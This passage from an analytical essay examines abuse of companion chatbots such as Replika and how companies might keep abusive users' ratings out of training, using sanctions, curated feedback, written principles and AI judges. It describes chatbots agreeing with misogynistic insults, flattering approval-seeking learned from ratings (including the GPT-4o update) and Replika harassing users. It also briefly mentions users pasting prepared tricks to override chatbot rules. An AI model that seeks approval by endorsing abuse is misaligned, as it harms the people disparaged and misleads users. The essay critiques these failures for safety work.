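Replika doesn't seem to have released the Bond, at least under that name. Neither of the two articles in its help section on mood and experience points is about the Bond. According to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?*, users earn points simply by chatting, and higher levels unlock rewards. The company adds that more interaction means "a happier Replika with a better mood". By that description, a man who insults women every evening earns points as fast as anyone else who chats as much.

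eSafety's guide to the app, *Replika*, last updated in January 2025, describes something a little closer to the Bond. It says the chatbot's mood depends on what the user says, how often they chat, and how many gifts or coins they buy for it in the app. A cruel message might spoil the mood, but the user could presumably repair it by spending money. Replika's own page about rating messages invites everyone to upvote and downvote and mentions no condition about conduct.

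### Suspensions, penalties and ended chats

According to McGlynn and colleagues, Replika's terms of service forbid users to upload abusive, harassing or hateful content and allow the company to suspend or close the accounts of people who do. Read literally, this ban covers "women are bitches". But the terms don't show how often Replika suspends or closes accounts, and McGlynn and colleagues found that some chatbot companies don't actively look for breaches of their own rules.

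Replika already acts automatically when a user mentions being under 18, by asking for a date of birth again or temporarily suspending access. It could also act automatically on abuse, but the blog post describes no similar response.

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, has penalised people for abusing its chatbot Luda. It had withdrawn the first version in January 2021, within weeks of launch, after a scandal that included users' sexual abuse of the chatbot and the chatbot's remarks about minorities. Like the Bond, a penalty for abusing the chatbot misses users who are nice to it but vile about women.

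Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a milder measure with a different purpose. The company let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case AI systems have welfare that matters morally. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who wanted harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when it could.

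Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It isn't supposed to end a chat when someone may be about to harm themselves or another person. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send anything more in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

The user can also still rate Claude's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so ending the chat doesn't by itself reduce the weight of an abusive user's votes. It may not need to, because Claude should have refused repeatedly before ending the chat, leaving the user few agreeing replies to upvote, though many refusals to downvote. The users who matter most for normalising replies are those whose chatbot agrees with them, and a chatbot that agrees with an insult is unlikely to end the chat over it.

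Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on whether abuse fell. The measure's main aim was to let the model leave a conversation, and it would achieve that even if the user immediately began abusing another chatbot.

### Whether sanctions change conduct

The best-known evidence that bans can work comes from Reddit, which closed several hateful forums in 2015. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two of them in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). More of the forums' users left Reddit than the researchers would have expected without the bans, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent.

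This is encouraging, but it carries over poorly to private chats. Closing a forum takes away an audience and the company of people who talk the same way, which someone chatting alone with Replika doesn't have. The people who moved to other Reddit forums also joined communities whose members and moderators could object to hate speech, while someone warned by a companion app goes back to the same chatbot, which may still agree with him. The finding about people leaving probably carries over better, since a ban keeps a user's abuse out of one company's data even if he moves to a competitor.

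A firm reply from the chatbot is the mildest sanction, if it counts as one. According to Taylor, Replika's bots could already tell abusers to stop in 2022. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) is the largest study of what users do after such replies. It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, recorded between April and August 2023, mostly on Chatbot Arena.

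Users mistreated the chatbot in an estimated 0.9 per cent of their messages. This included insults, threats and attempts to bully it out of its rules. The odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, allowing for factors such as the length of the conversation, and still 1.7 times as high after also allowing for whether the user had just been hostile. Apologies didn't calm users down either; hostile messages followed 3.2 per cent of apologies, compared with 1.7 per cent of other replies.

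The study can't show that firmness provokes abuse. Chatbots mostly refuse people who are asking for something they shouldn't get, and such people may be more hostile whatever the answer. The analysis also covers only replies that the user answered, so it leaves out any refusal that succeeded by making the user give up. The dataset has no user identifiers, so Zeng and colleagues couldn't check whether the same person behaved better the next day. None of these users faced a sanction that the researchers could study.

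In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share of user messages flagged as insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.53 per cent at the second message to 1.25 per cent at the twelfth. Ending a heated chat might prevent some of this hostility. Attempts to override the chatbot's rules, however, were most common in the first message. A user who arrives with a prepared trick can paste it into a new chat, so ending the old one returns him to the point where he is most likely to use it.

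Zeng and colleagues also found that the share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54 to 7.21 per cent across models. Most of the variation was already present in the first message, before the model had answered, so some models evidently attract more hostile users or tests. If companion apps are similar, a company known for enforcing its rules might get less abuse mainly because abusive people go elsewhere.

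In an older study, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) put 109 typical abusive or sexual remarks to systems including Alexa and Siri, and had 472 crowdworkers rate how appropriate the replies were. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusals scored highest, at 0.48. Telling the user off scored 0.42, while flirting and insulting the user back both scored 0.34. Telling the user off ranked third among replies to sexualised insults but eighth among replies to questions about the chatbot's gender or sexuality, so people seem to want firmer replies to more serious abuse.

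The crowdworkers were onlookers judging what would be acceptable at work, and Cercas Curry and Rieser acknowledge that the real test is whether abusive users stop. They removed raters who mostly gave high marks to sexual replies from adult chatbots. This was a sensible way to catch careless or malicious raters, but it would also have excluded some of the people whose behavior a sanction is meant to change. The study therefore supports polite refusal as a default that most people will accept, but doesn't show whether it deters abuse.

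### Civil users with bad votes

The strongest objection to using sanctions to protect training is that a user's conduct is separate from their ratings. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 ratings of normalising replies to show what happens if a company removes the ratings of everyone it sanctions for abuse.

| | Upvotes the reply | Flags the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Civil user | 300 upvotes, which still count | 200 flags, which still count |
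| Abusive user | 400 upvotes, which the company removes | 100 correct flags, which the company also removes |

The sanctions reduce the share of ratings that favour the normalising replies from 70 to 60 per cent. They have removed more than half of the harmful upvotes, but the training signal still favours those replies.

A civil user who upvotes a harmful reply may be sincere. If a chatbot tells a woman that her boyfriend's jealousy is a sign of love and she upvotes the reply, she has done nothing to deserve a warning, but her upvote has the same effect on training as an abuser's. A man can also ask politely whether women bring violence on themselves, and thank the chatbot for saying yes.

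A user who abuses a chatbot can also be right to flag its message. Suppose Replika keeps making sexual advances to a user, who finally calls it a disgusting pervert and marks its message "offensive". A program that measures how people treat their chatbots would detect the insult and might classify the victim as the offender. The company would then lose a justified report. Meta found with BlenderBot that even openly abusive users often give sound ratings.

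Sanctions will also affect people who haven't abused a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues searched for hostility with lists of typical phrases, then had a language model check a sample of the matches. Only 30 per cent of the apparent insults and 12 per cent of the matches for profanity were hostile to the chatbot. Quotations, fiction and role-play didn't count as hostile. A modern classifier should do much better than a list of phrases, but a mistake does much more harm here than when a company leaves out a vote. An abuse survivor who repeats what her former partner called her could lose her account. Any company that suspends people for abuse needs someone to hear appeals, but companion apps have few moderators.

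Judging the reply avoids much of this. In the same example, a classifier that recognised only 60 per cent of the normalising replies would remove 420 of the 700 upvotes, whoever had cast them, and the company could keep all 300 flags. Open abuse is still often easier to recognise than a reply that tacitly accepts it. That is a reason to look more closely at the replies an abusive user has upvoted, but not a good reason to discard all his ratings.

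Sanctions could even make the remaining data harder to clean. A user warned for slurs may give up his contempt for women, or may just express it without slurs. He would then resemble the trolls in Meta's experiments who sent only disguised abuse. The methods for removing bad ratings mostly made things worse when used against those trolls.

### Users' responsibility and the company's

McGlynn and colleagues object to the way companies assign blame. Replika's terms make users "solely responsible" for the messages they send. Character.AI's terms do the same for whatever users submit, and require them to cover the company's losses arising from their use of the service. A company that holds users responsible in this way will naturally sanction them when something goes wrong.

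McGlynn and colleagues reply that the chatbot wrote the other half of the conversation. In a role-play of rape, it continues the story and acts out the abuse. In many of the cases they examined, the user had not bypassed a safeguard, and the model was following its own operating instructions. They want companies to ask why the model complied before asking whether the user misused it.

Chatbots also mistreat people who have done nothing wrong, which sanctions on users would not prevent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that users had posted to Reddit's Replika forum and identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, including verbal abuse and hate. Users reported harassment whatever relationship they had chosen for the chatbot, according to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, an account of the study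 by Namvarpour and colleagues.

There is still a good case for holding users responsible. A man who types an insult and then upvotes the chatbot for agreeing has freely chosen to do both. It would be hard for him to claim that users see nothing wrong with this, since Taylor reports a consensus on Reddit that berating the chatbots is wrong. His choices also affect other people if the company trains on them. The case is stronger against somebody who builds a violent character on Character.AI and shares it, because strangers will then talk to it. McGlynn and colleagues divide responsibility for such a character between its creator, the person who chats with it and the platform.

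They don't excuse users altogether, either. They note that in England and Wales it is already a crime to send a grossly offensive or obscene message over a public network, even if nobody receives it. They think this might cover some role-plays of rape or child abuse, but that prosecutions are unlikely. They also propose a new offence for companies and individuals who deploy a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They object to treating abuse as *solely* the user's fault, so they could accept a ban on an abusive user as long as the company also fixed the model.

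Some people would say that an abusive user should be left alone because a chatbot is a harmless outlet. A Reddit user quoted by Taylor thought that practising abuse in private might damage the user and lead to abuse of real people, but also that taking out aggression on a chatbot was "infinitely better than abusing a real human". In 2022 Taylor knew of no studies on how abusing chatbots affects people, so neither claim had much evidence behind it. If the outlet theory is right, a ban could do harm. But the theory gives the company no reason to train on what the abusive user says, so it could leave his account open and exclude his abusive chats, and his votes on them, from training.

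A user's bad behavior doesn't make the company less responsible for its chatbot's reply. Banning the user is easy and looks decisive, while finding out why the model agreed takes work, so the company may ban the user without looking for the fault. It can test whether the fault remains by sending the same insult from a new account with no history of abuse. If the chatbot still answers "They sure are", other users can get the same reply despite the ban.

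## Replacing users' ratings with curated feedback

A company that bans an abusive user still has to train its chatbot to give a better answer. It can't do that with users' ratings if most of the people who see the reply enjoy the abuse. *Curated feedback* replaces ordinary users' ratings with feedback from chosen people or from a model applying written principles.

The company can collect it as model answers. Someone on a chosen team reads "women are bitches" and writes what the chatbot should say back. The chatbot then learns to imitate that answer by minimising

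−sum over the words of log(chance the chatbot gives to the next word of the answer)

This is supervised fine-tuning. It makes the written answer more likely and other answers, on the whole, less likely, but the example doesn't show which of the others is worst. The chatbot could learn the right answer to this insult and still be as likely to endorse the next insult as to ignore it.

Trained annotators can supply the missing comparison. They might rank replies that challenge the user highest, silence second, and replies that agree last. A reward model learns from these rankings much as it would from users' votes.

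A model can also judge replies. The company gives it a conversation, two replies and a principle, such as "prefer the reply that shows less contempt for women", and then trains the reward model on its choices or uses its score directly as the reward. A model is far cheaper than a panel of people, so it can judge every kind of conversation, including the ordinary ones that Meta scored only for hearts.

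### Replika's model answers

Replika tried the first method, probably in 2022. Its team put together several hundred sample answers on subjects including racism, sexism, fatphobia, discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, violence, and physical and sexual abuse. They gradually fine-tuned the model on these answers, hoping to teach it to stand up for itself, stop condoning violence and say clearly that discrimination is unacceptable. After A/B tests and a "sanity check", they concluded that this worked "reasonably well in short contexts" but wasn't a cure-all.

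The team gives no figures. Its A/B tests also relied partly on users' "offensive" flags, so the company was using users' judgement to check answers that were meant to correct that judgement. In a better test, reviewers would read random replies from both versions without knowing which version each reply came from.

Several hundred answers is also not many. Replika names eight subjects and says there were many more. If 400 answers were spread evenly over just those eight, 50 would be about sexism, and they would have to cover insults, jokes, rape myths and bad advice about jealous boyfriends. A model can generalize from one case to another, and Replika was counting on this. But the company was also training on upvotes, which may have pushed the model the other way. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, adding safety examples did little good while the model was still rewarded for winning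 approval in the rest of the data. Curated answers probably have to replace the votes on abusive conversations, not just supplement them.

In conversations about self-harm, Replika picks from a set of prepared replies instead of letting the model write one. It also has scripts, designed with cognitive behavioural therapists, that guide users through panic or distress. McGlynn and colleagues found no evidence that Replika uses prepared replies for misogyny too. Such replies would be safe, but a man who insults women every evening would soon have seen them all many times.

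### Why long chats are the harder test

McGlynn and colleagues think success in short conversations is a weak result for a companion app, because people use these apps for months and abuse comes to seem normal over many exchanges. They want companies to test whether a chatbot challenges abuse in long conversations.

There are good technical reasons to expect trouble in long chats. A language model continues the text it is given. A typical example answer follows a single insult, but two hundred messages into a chat, the text may include dozens of the chatbot's own friendly, agreeing replies, and the most natural continuation is another such reply. The user can also argue back, or point out that the chatbot agreed with him yesterday.

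Small failure rates add up too. If a chatbot handles an insult properly 98 per cent of the time, the chance that it handles 50 insults without a slip is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. This assumes that the success rate stays constant, but it may well fall. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew.

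Writing good example replies for long chats is awkward because the user's next message depends on what the chatbot just said. A specialist can write a good reply to message 200 only if the earlier messages already exist. The company could use real conversations, with users' permission, or have another model play the user and ask specialists to grade the whole exchange.

### Written principles and AI judges

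In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version of training on written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised each reply against one of 16 principles, then rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten replies. In a second stage, the model produced pairs of replies, and an AI judge chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers then trained a reward model on those choices and on people's judgements of which replies were more helpful.

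Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was less evasive. So a company can get a usable signal about harm without asking its users. The helpfulness judgements can still train the chatbot to seek approval, if the people making them like to see it agree.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for its principles. Anthropic says it uses the document to generate training conversations and to rank possible replies. OpenAI also turns its equivalent, the Model Spec, into training examples.

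A principle has no effect unless training rewards it. McGlynn and colleagues point out that the Model Spec already contained the instruction "Don't be sycophantic" when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. The new signal from users' ratings weakened that instruction's influence.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people could include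 a user's girlfriend who never sees the chat.

In the new text, OpenAI also warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). A judge applying that principle would have a reason to mark down the reply "They sure are" even if the user liked it.

But the revision describes what OpenAI wants, and the company concedes that current models don't fully live up to it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters a lot for normalising replies, because a judge needs the most help with borderline ones.

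### What to say to a user who insults women

The firmest rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its "red-line principles," prohibit using models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that they haven't changed. They don't settle the case of a man who calls women bitches, because his language falls far short of those harms.

Below it, OpenAI is wary of telling people what to think. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* embraced "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. The October 2026 version keeps much of this caution. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model can raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, and can give users a chance to reflect, for instance by suggesting that they will regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would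 decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

McGlynn and colleagues go further and recommend that companies require their models to "actively challenge" statements that normalise violence against women. In March 2026, they found no such published requirement at OpenAI or Replika. They were also uneasy about Replika's policy of leaving "room for dialogue" with hateful users, which the company hoped would lead people to explore their feelings.

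Suppose a man has just been dumped and types the insult. Here are three possible answers:

- "They sure are."
- "That sounds painful. What happened?"
- "That sounds painful. She treated you badly, but that's her, not all women. What happened?"

The first reply fails by either standard. A judge looking for reflection might pass the second as a good start, while one looking for a challenge would fail it. The third should satisfy both, since it gives him something to consider and lets him draw the conclusion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often took neutral replies as approval, which is a reason to prefer the third.

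McGlynn and colleagues demand that the model challenge only statements that normalise violence, such as a man's claim that his girlfriend made him hit her. For misogynistic remarks in general, they ask that the company's specification cover them and that the model be able to refuse, challenge or calm things down, which leaves room for judgement about coarse language.

They also want rules on gendered violence to have the same standing as rules on child safety, which users can't override. Under the December 2025 Model Spec, the model was not to engage in gratuitous abuse of individuals "unless explicitly instructed to do so", and Mowshowitz notes that users can still override the principles at that level. If challenging misogyny were only a default, a man could switch it off by telling the chatbot to stop lecturing him. Allowing that seems fair enough for crude jokes, but it would be a bad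 rule when a man is looking for reassurance about hitting someone.

### Bringing in specialists

The best measurements of what specialists can add come from mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and analysed and rated the safety of the models' replies. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI also estimated that the updated model was more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

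These results are encouraging, especially for long chats. They don't show how much the clinicians contributed, because the two models differed in many other ways. OpenAI also chose the clinicians and defined what counted as undesirable.

Specialists' time is expensive, but a company can use less of it by asking them to write criteria for good replies instead of rating each reply. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model then checked chatbots' answers against them. HealthBench is a test, but a company could use similar scores as a reward in training. For example, a worker at a women's refuge might write that a good answer to a woman whose jealous boyfriend checks her phone doesn't treat this as affection, and a model could apply that criterion to thousands of replies.

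McGlynn and colleagues want specialists in gender-based violence to help design safety tests. They also want these specialists and survivors' organisations to have a named role in defining which harms users can report. No laboratory seems to have published results for such specialists comparable to those for clinicians, so the case for using them rests on their expertise. For example, they would recognise a request for help "checking she's safe" as possible surveillance, where an ordinary annotator might see only concern.

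### How far trained judges agree about abuse

Curated judges have their own prejudices, and they disagree with each other. Cercas Curry and colleagues found disagreement even among the eight similar annotators they used for *ConvAbuse*. All were gender studies students in their early twenties, six were women and two non-binary, and seven were white. The researchers revised the instructions over three rounds and discussed difficult examples with the annotators, but didn't force them to agree.

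The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| What the annotators had to decide | α |
|---|---|
| Whether a message was sexual harassment | 0.84 |
| Whether it was abusive at all | 0.69 |
| Whether it was sexist | 0.63 |
| How severe the abuse was | 0.46 |
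| Whether the abuse was explicit or implicit | 0.26 |

The students mostly agreed about sexual harassment but much less about sexism, partly because some of them considered all sexual harassment sexist. The lowest score is the most worrying because McGlynn and colleagues think chatbots do much of their normalising implicitly. The students sometimes couldn't agree whether an indirect remark was abuse. In one difficult message, the user asked whether the chatbot enjoyed thinking the user was stupid, then added, "You are a woman, aren't you?"

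A more varied panel would probably agree less. Experts disagree too. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

A company can keep annotators' disagreements in its data. Cercas Curry and colleagues published every annotator's labels as well as the combined ones, because a majority vote can erase a minority's view. If three of eight annotators think a reply excuses violence, the company could train the reward model to predict 3/8, or send the reply to a specialist. It still has to decide how many objections are enough to treat a reply as harmful, and the choice of rule matters. In *ConvAbuse*, 27 per cent of the messages were judged abusive by at least one annotator, but only 20 per cent of all individual labels marked a message as abusive.

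An AI judge gives more consistent verdicts, but it may have learned its prejudices from the same web text as the chatbot. McGlynn and colleagues stress that companies trying to remove bias don't start from a neutral position, because the training data already contains misogyny. A judge that has learned a rape myth could apply it consistently. Companies therefore need people to check the judge, preferably people who know the myths.

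These problems are not a reason to go back to users' votes. Users have prejudices too, and a company can't give them instructions, ask them about a rating or choose a more balanced group. It can at least see when annotators disagree, whereas a thumbs-up from a user who enjoys an insult looks like any other.

### New abuse and ordinary users

A fixed set of answers goes out of date. Abusive communities invent slang, and an answer written in 2022 won't mention a term that appeared last month. Written principles hold up better, because a judge can recognise contempt in unfamiliar words if it can work out what they mean. Replika responds faster to controversial news by writing scripted replies while it works on the model. Even so, somebody has to notice the new slang first, and users often will before the company does.

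Experts also don't represent users. Someone who works with abused women sees the worst outcomes every day and may see danger in a harmless complaint. Meta's researchers raised a similar concern about annotators, whose guidelines may not match what people want from a chatbot. If specialists graded every reply, the chatbot might learn to treat every quarrel as a warning sign and give a helpline number to a woman who only wanted to complain about her husband's cooking.

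The sensible reply is to limit what the specialists decide. They can judge whether an answer excuses violence, while users continue to judge whether it was funny. When both questions apply, as with a joke about rape, the company should give priority to the specialists' judgment, because the joke mainly harms people who aren't in the chat.

### Whether removing votes shuts the public out

A more political objection is that ratings are one of the few ways the public can influence a chatbot, and that curated feedback would give this influence to people the company picks. Cooper and Zafiroglu supply much of the material for this objection, though they use it to make a different argument.

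They argue that one-click ratings already narrow participation. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it invited free-form reports of harm and offered prizes of $500 in credits for the best ones. It later relied more on buttons, whose results are easier to use in training. Users rate replies alone, can't discuss them through the buttons and can't revise their ratings. Only people who use ChatGPT can rate it, which excludes those affected only by other people's use of it.

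This last point weakens the objection considerably. If users vote, the man who insults women has a say in how the chatbot answers him, but his girlfriend doesn't. A panel with survivors and women's organisations would include people left out of the voting, so replacing votes could widen participation on this subject.

It would depend on who chose the panel and what the panel could change. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe several experiments in consulting the public. Meta held community forums on rules for generative AI, Google ran discussions with historically underrepresented groups in the United States, and Anthropic used a public process to draft a constitution. In Anthropic's project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles. A model trained on the resulting constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles,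 and did about as well on tests of language and maths.

Members of the public can write principles that work, but Cooper and Zafiroglu object that in such exercises people comment on a model's output while the company keeps control of what it builds and why. They also doubt that consensus is always possible or desirable, especially when the company running the process has a commercial interest in reaching consensus. These criticisms of consultation are fair, but they apply even more to a thumbs-up button. A company that stops counting votes on abuse should therefore publish its rules and give people another way to object to them.

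### Letting flags choose the cases

A company can use users' ratings and flags to choose which replies to examine, then have a curated panel of judges decide what the chatbot should learn from those replies. The ratings and flags don't count toward the reward used in training.

Suppose a user flags a reply as offensive. An AI judge reads it with the conversation and applies the company's principles. If the judge is confident, its verdict becomes a training label. If it is unsure, or if a person checking a sample of its verdicts disagrees, the case goes to a specialist, who grades the reply and perhaps writes a better one.

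Curated feedback deals with bad flags. If a user flags the chatbot for challenging his insult, a system that counts flags learns not to challenge insults. Here the judge can decide that the challenge was right, and the company gains a good example of how to respond. A single user with an unpopular but justified complaint can also change the chatbot, which one vote could hardly do.

Flags alone would still miss the replies that users enjoy, so the company has to look elsewhere as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app produces a million replies a week and its reviewers can read 1,000 of them:

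| How the company picked the replies | Replies read | Normalising replies found |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged them | 300 | 15 |
| Users upvoted them after insulting a group | 400 | 160 |
| At random | 300 | 1 |

The upvoted replies yield by far the most examples to learn from. The random sample yields almost none, but it is the only one of the three that can be used to estimate how common the problem is across the app. Finding one normalising reply in 300 suggests about 3,300 a week, though with a sample this small the true number could be under 100 or as high as 18,000. An AI judge could read a much larger random sample, and the reviewers could check some of its verdicts, including some on replies it had passed.

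Replika already collects another signal that could help with long chats. At a certain point in a session, it asks how the conversation makes the user feel and offers "happy", "neutral" and "sad". A run of sad answers could trigger a review of the whole conversation, even if no single message deserved a flag. This signal would miss a man who feels happy while insulting women, so it could only add to the other methods.

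Curating feedback means that strangers, or at least a program, will read intimate conversations. A user who flags a reply might reasonably expect that, but one who only upvotes it might not. The company should ask permission and remove names before a person reads anything. Small companies that make companion apps will also struggle to pay for specialists, though several could share a panel and its criteria.

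Users who flag a reply should also hear what came of it. Only 11 per cent of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI reported any follow-up. The vast majority of them were satisfied with the response, though they numbered only about 17. A short message with the judge's decision and the principle behind it would give users reasoning they could dispute, and the company could let them appeal to a person.
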